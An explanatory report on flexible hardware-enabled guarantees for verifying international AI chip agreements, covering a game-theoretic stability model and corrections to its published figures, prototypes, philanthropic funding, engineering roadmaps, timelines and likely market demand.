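The agreement is stable if the first value is below 1. At the thresholds in Aarne and Petrie's summary, it is 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.01, which slightly favours defection. Under the same assumptions about defeat and catastrophe, their appendix correctly gives the limit for q as 74 per cent, so they seem to have rounded it up in the summary.

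| Chance that the first defector wins | First defector's expected value | Rival's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 60% | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| 74% | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 75% | 1.01 | 0.34 |
| 90% | 1.22 | 0.14 |
| 100% | 1.35 | 0 |

Two other errors matter more. The summary says victory is worth at least 1.5 times the present balance, but the appendix says at most 1.5 times. Only the appendix's version supports the conclusion, because a more valuable victory makes defection more tempting. The appendix also says cooperation is stable for any q if p is greater than 1/W, where W is the value of victory. Setting q to 1 in the formula gives a threshold of 1 − 1/W instead. If W is 3, the correct threshold is 67 per cent, not the printed 33 per cent. A government that used the printed figure could think an agreement was safe when its rival had good reason to leave.

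The result depends heavily on W. Aarne and Petrie say that a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount would put W between 2 and 10. They choose 1.5 as a compromise between that view and the view of a state that cared little about further gains. With p at 10 per cent and W at 2, the agreement is stable only if q is below 56 per cent. With W at 3, the limit falls to 37 per cent, so a state would defect even if moving first gave it no advantage.

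They base the 10 per cent partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median answer was at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Their estimate is higher because the survey did not assume an uncontrolled race and probably left out lesser catastrophes, such as a war between great powers.

Aarne and Petrie accept that states would probably rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed by AI. If losing to a rival is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the limit for q drops from 74 to 61 per cent, because a failed gamble is less bad. They expect their general conclusion to hold under such changes, but this one leaves a much smaller margin.

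A state that is already ahead may also have little reason to join. If it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, W is 1.5 and p is 10 per cent, it expects 1.08 from racing and 1 from an equal agreement. It would join if it estimated the risk of catastrophe at above about 17 per cent, or if the other side offered concessions that raised the agreement's value to more than 1.08.

### Why verification may hold better

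Verification-only agreements do better in this model because a rival's quick response keeps q close to 50 per cent. If quick detection holds q to 60 per cent, the first defector expects 0.81 and has no reason to cheat. In a one-sided failure, q could approach 100 per cent, so the defector would expect up to 1.35 and its rival almost nothing.

A verification-only agreement can collapse very quickly because the chips can still run anything, so both sides could start forbidden training on the same day. An enforced ruleset would slow this down. Aarne and Petrie observe that a more dangerous collapse might even make the agreement more stable, because both sides would have more reason to avoid it. If p rises to 20 per cent and q is still 60 per cent, the defector's expected value falls to 0.72.

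That reasoning covers only deliberate defection. A state might also leave because it wrongly believes its rival has cheated, and random inspections will produce some false alarms. In the model, any detected breach ends the agreement. Aarne and Petrie point out that real behaviour ranges from refusing one inspection to training a forbidden model in a secret data centre, and that stability may depend on how states handle the cases in between. They suggest that an offender could accept more intrusive inspections for a time to rebuild trust.

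Missing chips need a different remedy. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring chips to have operating licences. The parties could then refuse to license chips that a state reports as lost, and prove that they had refused. Those chips would stop working wherever they were. But the devices would no longer be verification-only, and somebody would again have the power to switch them off.

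## How far has the engineering got?

By December 2026 nobody had publicly demonstrated a complete flexHEG. Data centres already use some of the necessary parts for other purposes, and a few small groups have built prototypes of other parts.

The parts in daily use are the ones that need no new enclosure, such as Nvidia's confidential computing and Amazon's network cards. The closest product to a sealed accelerator that customers can buy is still Private Machines' sealed server. According to HashiCorp's *Private Machines*, the server works with Vault, HashiCorp's program for storing passwords and keys, so businesses can use it with software they already have.

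### The prototypes

The first flexHEG prototype was under way in August 2024. Petrie and colleagues described a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf components, with open-source hardware and software, for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. An H100 cost several times as much, so the prototype must have used a much smaller chip. Its builders wanted to give other researchers something to improve and to have something concrete to show interest groups. They did not intend it to meet all the security requirements.

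In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne briefly mentioned an existing prototype that takes high-resolution measurements of an accelerator's power use. It measures the chip from outside, so it can be added to existing hardware but cannot block anything. The 2026 experiments with current probes on single H200 GPUs are better evidence of what such a device can do, because they have published detection rates and included attempts to disguise the training.

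Work on enclosures is harder to judge. The start-up TamperSec makes enclosures for AI hardware. In a post recruiting engineers for the company, Jonathan H says its product prevents nanometre-scale modifications to AI chips. The new engineers were to design sensor layers and conductive traces, which suggests a mesh like those in bank security modules. The post is the company's own description of its product, so it does not show how well the enclosure resists attack.

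Attackers could plausibly alter an AI chip with a focused ion beam. Jonathan H argues that such a beam can alter features as small as about 7 nanometres, while the smallest features on an H100 measure 9 to 12 nanometres. The estimate is based on TSMC making the H100 with its 3-nanometre process, but TSMC uses an older process with larger features. This makes the chip easier to alter and strengthens the argument for keeping such tools away from it.

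Another group presented tests of GPU self-destruction using commercially available products at the security conference BSides Las Vegas in 2025. They suggest packaging valuable chips at the factory with an active tamper sensor that triggers the destruction. They call their method immediately deployable. That may be true of the destructive part, but a data centre would also need a sensor that almost never gives a false alarm.

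A team listed by PL Network, a directory of technology projects, says it has shown prototypes of open, tamper-proof computing hardware at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere. The hardware is meant to check its own use against policies such as export controls and disable itself after a violation. As with TamperSec, this description comes from the team building the hardware.

Other prototypes need no new hardware. The French company Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit working on AI risks, built a demonstration in which one party controls how another uses its AI model. It runs in an enclave, a protected area inside an Intel processor. FLI's *Hardware-Backed Compute Governance* imagines the United States leasing advanced models to allies without exposing the models or the allies' data. The demonstration's code is open source and builds on BlindAI, which the security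 firm Quarkslab has audited. FLI says the demonstration is not necessarily deployable as it stands, because it ran on ordinary processors and some hardware attacks would still work against it.

Petrie and Aarne write that Mithril and another company, EQTY Lab, were also developing signed records of how a model was trained. Keys in the main processor and the GPU sign a record of the software loaded at the start, and a temporary key signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor who receives the full logs can check them against the signatures.

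These records cover what goes into the GPU more fully than what happens once a program is running. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Orenbach and colleagues, 2026) points out that GPU attestation checks programs only when they are loaded, so an attack on a running program can go undetected. It proposes recording the program's execution path on both processors. The work targets safety-critical embedded systems, whereas a data centre would need the same evidence from thousands of GPUs at once.

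### Designs nobody has built

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a much more tightly integrated device than a network card. Thousands of small security blocks inside future AI chips would each check separately for an up-to-date authorisation, so defeating a single circuit would not unlock the chip. Because the blocks have to be part of a new chip design, the proposal cannot help with accelerators already in use.

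Cankaya and colleagues instead designed their gateway at the edge of a data centre to avoid any processor that both sides have to trust. They cite a survey which concludes that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A passive optical splitter copies the light on the line that carries hashes to the inspectors. The owner can use the copy to confirm that only the expected hashes leave the building, but cannot change them.

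The gateway also has to replace some random numbers in the traffic, because either side could hide messages in them. To replace them, each side commits to a secret number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. That is far cheaper than a flexHEG, but the gateway could not stop a forbidden computation inside the building.

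### Who has paid for the work

Most of the traceable money comes from a few philanthropists. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists nine recommended grants worth $4.1 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was to provide $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $1 million and the entrepreneur Blake Borgeson $0.4 million. FLI's *2024 Grants* confirms that it took part in the round.

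| Recipient | Recommended grant |
|---|---|
| Amodo Design | $1,229,000 |
| Earendil, Security Layers Project | $778,000 |
| Earendil, Standards Infrastructure Project | $564,000 |
| University of Southern California | $512,000 |
| TamperSec | $461,000 |
| Oregon State University | $271,000 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | $233,000 |
| Mila | $29,000 |
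| Center for AI Safety | $22,000 |

About three quarters of the money was for three companies: Amodo Design, Earendil and TamperSec. Apart from the two Earendil projects, the grants are for "general support", so the list does not show what device any recipient was supposed to build. The Survival and Flourishing Fund warned that some grants might not go ahead and that others might be added.

Tallinn paid for more prototyping through a separate channel. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* lists $500,000 for Saturn Data, $200,000 for Lightcone Infrastructure and $100,000 for Jacob Lagerros, all in 2024. The grant to Lagerros appears twice, so the total is $800,000 or $900,000. Lagerros founded Ulyssean in 2025. Entrepreneur First, a start-up investor, says the company builds software and hardware for mission-critical operations in AI data centres. That could include security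 hardware, but the description doesn't mention flexHEGs.

Together these grants come to about $5 million. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, later offered $2 million to $10 million for a wider range of security mechanisms on AI chips. Its *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* includes enclosures that can be fitted to leading Nvidia GPUs, and adversarial testing, in which people try to break the devices. Longview would also consider a first grant of $2 million to $10 million for a dedicated flexHEG research organisation, which would aim to produce working devices within two to three years.

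Longview thinks an enclosure probably cannot stop overt adversaries from tampering successfully, and that the best opportunity is to deter covert ones. A device that only deterred covert tampering would suit verification but not enforcement.

ARIA paid for the three-part report, but its larger programme in this area, *Scaling Trust*, has a different purpose. The programme has nearly £50 million to help AI agents coordinate, negotiate and verify one another's claims securely, so that money should not be counted as flexHEG funding. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the programme funded short exploratory projects, including some on physical trust and one on supply-chain data that outsiders can check cryptographically. Such work could help inspectors track guarantee processors from the factory.

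### Dalrymple's six subproblems

In a talk on 8 February 2025, Davidad divided the design into six smaller problems, which he said were "still not all completely solved". They correspond to the six components whose feasibility Petrie and colleagues assessed in their 2024 interim report.

| Subproblem | Assessment in August 2024 | Closest match in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Secure enclosure | Engineers could probably adapt existing enclosures, but nobody knew how hard states would find them to break | A certified sealed server, and radio sensors tested on ordinary computers |
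| Self-disablement | Factories could make one-time fuses, but someone had to design the circuit | Tests of GPU destruction with commercial products |
| Guarantee processor | An off-the-shelf design could work | Open-source roots of trust, and AMD's protected chips, which are not yet in production |
| Interlock | Probably possible, at a cost that depends on the accelerator | Amazon's network cards |
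| Rule updates | Possible, but recovery from a faulty update needed work | Software update systems that require several signatures |
| Encrypted links | Possible, but perhaps too expensive | Nvidia racks that encrypt all internal links |

Encrypted links have advanced the most. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues were unsure whether Nvidia would add the circuits these links need in multi-GPU systems. Nvidia now sells them because its customers want confidential computing. Rule updates have advanced far less, since no group of rival governments has tried to run a system for making them.

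Davidad is less certain about solving the physical problems than the software ones. He points to HACMS, a research programme at the US defence agency DARPA, as proof that engineers can write software with no exploitable bugs. Some of the remaining work is laborious but well defined, such as adding Nvidia's drivers to the seL4 kernel and proving them correct. He expects AI to make this much cheaper.

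For the enclosure, he wants sensors for every way of breaking in and a source of ultrasonic and electromagnetic noise to hide any signals that leak out. He argues from physics that this is feasible. Because a closed surface surrounds the device and signals weaken with distance, it should be possible to list every way information could escape and block each one. This is a reason to think the enclosure is physically possible, but it gives little idea of the cost, and an attacker would need only one channel that the designers missed.

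For self-disablement, Petrie and colleagues favour antifuses, tiny components that permanently change from blocking current to conducting it. They asked in 2024 whether an automated focused ion beam could quickly repair antifuses, and this is still unknown. If the beam could do this, a state might restore disabled accelerators in large numbers.

### The four-project roadmap

Petrie and Aarne's 2025 roadmap is for an outside group working with little help from chip makers. Its goals are a tamper-evident enclosure, an interlock in the network card and automatic checking of compute graphs, at a cost of $10 million to $100 million.

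| Project | Person-years | Main deliverables |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2 to 10 | A recommended design using existing technology, with evidence that it is secure and not too disruptive |
| Guarantee processor | 12 to 44 | Advice on using existing processors, and an open-source circuit design for other companies to include in their hardware |
| Accurate compute graph | About 24 | A language for describing work on many accelerators, and ways to check each operation |
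| Automatic rule checks | 14 or more | Algorithms that read the logs from many devices and decide whether the work followed a rule |
| Total | About 52 to 92 | |

The upper figure could be too low, because Petrie and Aarne allow that both the enclosure and the rule checks may need more work. They also give no estimate for combining the four results. That stage includes making ordinary frontier workloads run efficiently on the finished system and another round of attacks by outside testers.

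If a person-year costs $300,000, labour for the four projects would cost $16 million to $28 million. At that rate, the grants from 2024 would pay for about 17 person-years, a third of the lowest estimate of 52. The smallest budget in the roadmap, $10 million, would provide about $190,000 for each of those 52 person-years, which would have to cover test chips as well as salaries.

The rule checks need an accurate compute graph, which needs a trustworthy processor, which needs an enclosure, but much of the work on these projects can still go on in parallel. The compute graph project, for example, would begin by recording exactly when programs run and memory changes on several kinds of accelerator. Researchers could do this and build a first version on an ordinary programmable network card, leaving security until later.

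The simplest rule checks would count linked accelerators and the operations used to produce a result. Later ones might recognise reinforcement learning, measure how long a language model reasons before it answers, or confirm that a developer ran a safety test properly. If compute graphs prove too difficult, Petrie and Aarne would keep the same processor and enclosure but use automatic classification instead. The 2026 experiments on recognising training make that fallback more credible than when they wrote, though it would still be a weaker system.

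In an essay for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Ammann and Dalrymple propose a similar plan, a three-year programme with about $30 million of funding. They estimate the work at 52 to 92 person-years, which would require 17 to 31 full-time staff. The programme would end with a prototype at technology readiness level 5 or 6, meaning it works in realistic conditions but is not ready for production. Industry would then take over.

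They want either a programme modelled on DARPA's or a focused research organisation, a non-profit set up to solve one technical problem within a fixed time. They warn against disconnected academic grants, which they think would produce slow, scattered work with little relevance to frontier hardware. The 2024 round made nine grants to eight recipients or partnerships, which looks rather like what they warn against, although most of the money went to companies.

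### Can it arrive in time?

Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027 because companies planned to build huge data centres between 2025 and 2030. Even if the most dangerous AI came several years later, developers might train it on hardware from that period.

A fully integrated flexHEG will miss the date by years. Petrie and Aarne's estimates add up to 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work until the new chips displace the old ones in frontier development. If chip makers began in December 2026, that would happen between mid-2030 and late 2034.

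The total includes 2.7 to 3.9 years for replacing old chips, which depends on how fast the world's stock of chips grows. Epoch AI found that the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips doubled every 10 months. At that rate, the stock grows 9- to 26-fold during the replacement period, so chips from before the change end up providing 4 to 11 per cent of the computing power. If the doubling time rose to 15 months, reaching the same shares would take 4 to 5.9 years.

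Petrie and Aarne estimate that a retrofit or firmware update would take 2 to 4 years if integration turns out to be easy. A project started in April 2025 would have finished between 2027 and 2029, and one started now would finish between late 2028 and late 2030. Missing 2027 matters less for retrofits than for integrated hardware, because owners could add the devices to accelerators they had already bought. But the devices don't exist yet, and the Institute for Progress programme would not have a mature prototype before the end of 2029 even if it began next month.

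AI could speed up work most in the last two projects, which are largely mathematics and code. They account for 38 of the 52 person-years in the low estimate. The guarantee processor dominates the high estimate, and its engineers have to wait for a factory to make test chips and for other people to attack the chips.

### Who would buy it?

Petrie and Aarne ranked tamper resistance lower in their roadmap because they expected companies to develop it anyway to protect model weights. Ammann and Dalrymple say that market participants are unlikely to develop flexible hardware-enabled guarantees on their own, and even less likely to do so in time. Both views can be right if the market supplies the secure enclosure but not the auditable processor inside it. Since 2025, AMD has announced chips protected against physical attack and Nvidia has extended encryption to whole racks, which fits that reading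 fairly well.

AI companies have a clear commercial reason to protect model weights, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce and are stored in files that a thief can copy. Longview reported that AI companies were hiring hardware security specialists. Besides physical protection, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires accelerators in its most protected systems to run only authorised code with a valid signature. A guarantee processor would need much the same control over what enters the chip.

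An AI company wants to keep thieves out and will insist on being able to open, repair and reset its own machines. But a foreign government that relies on a flexHEG needs protection against the company itself. The same mesh and sensors could serve both, but to protect the government, someone other than the owner would have to control the keys and approve repairs, and a company has no commercial reason to pay for that.

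Ammann and Dalrymple hope there will be a market for verification itself. They compare AI models to used cars before odometers, when only the seller knew how worn a car was. Developers might pay to prove that a model had passed a safety test, and cloud companies might pay to prove that nobody had altered a customer's work. Most of these buyers would probably accept the signature of a chip maker they already trust, so Nvidia's existing attestation may be enough for them.

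Export rules were the other expected source of demand. Longview cited US rules that required developers who stored frontier weights in certain countries to prevent direct access to them and limit how fast data could leave. Those requirements came from the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. In May 2025, two days before most of the framework was due to take effect, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it in the meantime. This removed one of the few legal reasons for a company to buy this kind of hardware.

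Interest in tracking exported chips continued. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act the same month, with location verification as its main requirement. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* argues that reliable location reports could also help honest owners show that their chips had not been diverted.

Location checks need far less engineering than a flexHEG. In the version Longview wanted to fund, servers at known places send signals to a chip and time its replies. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in glass fibre, so each extra millisecond in a round trip means the chip could be up to 100 kilometres further away. Longview asked for accuracy of 100 to 500 kilometres, so all delays together can total only a few milliseconds. An early prototype already existed, but it relied on the server's main processor, and Longview wanted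 the Nvidia chip to sign the replies itself.

Nvidia now offers its own technology for detecting smuggled chips. If this technology satisfies the US government, export policy will create demand for tracking software and perhaps better-protected keys, but chip makers will have little reason to add the enclosure or the independent processor that an agreement between rival states requires.
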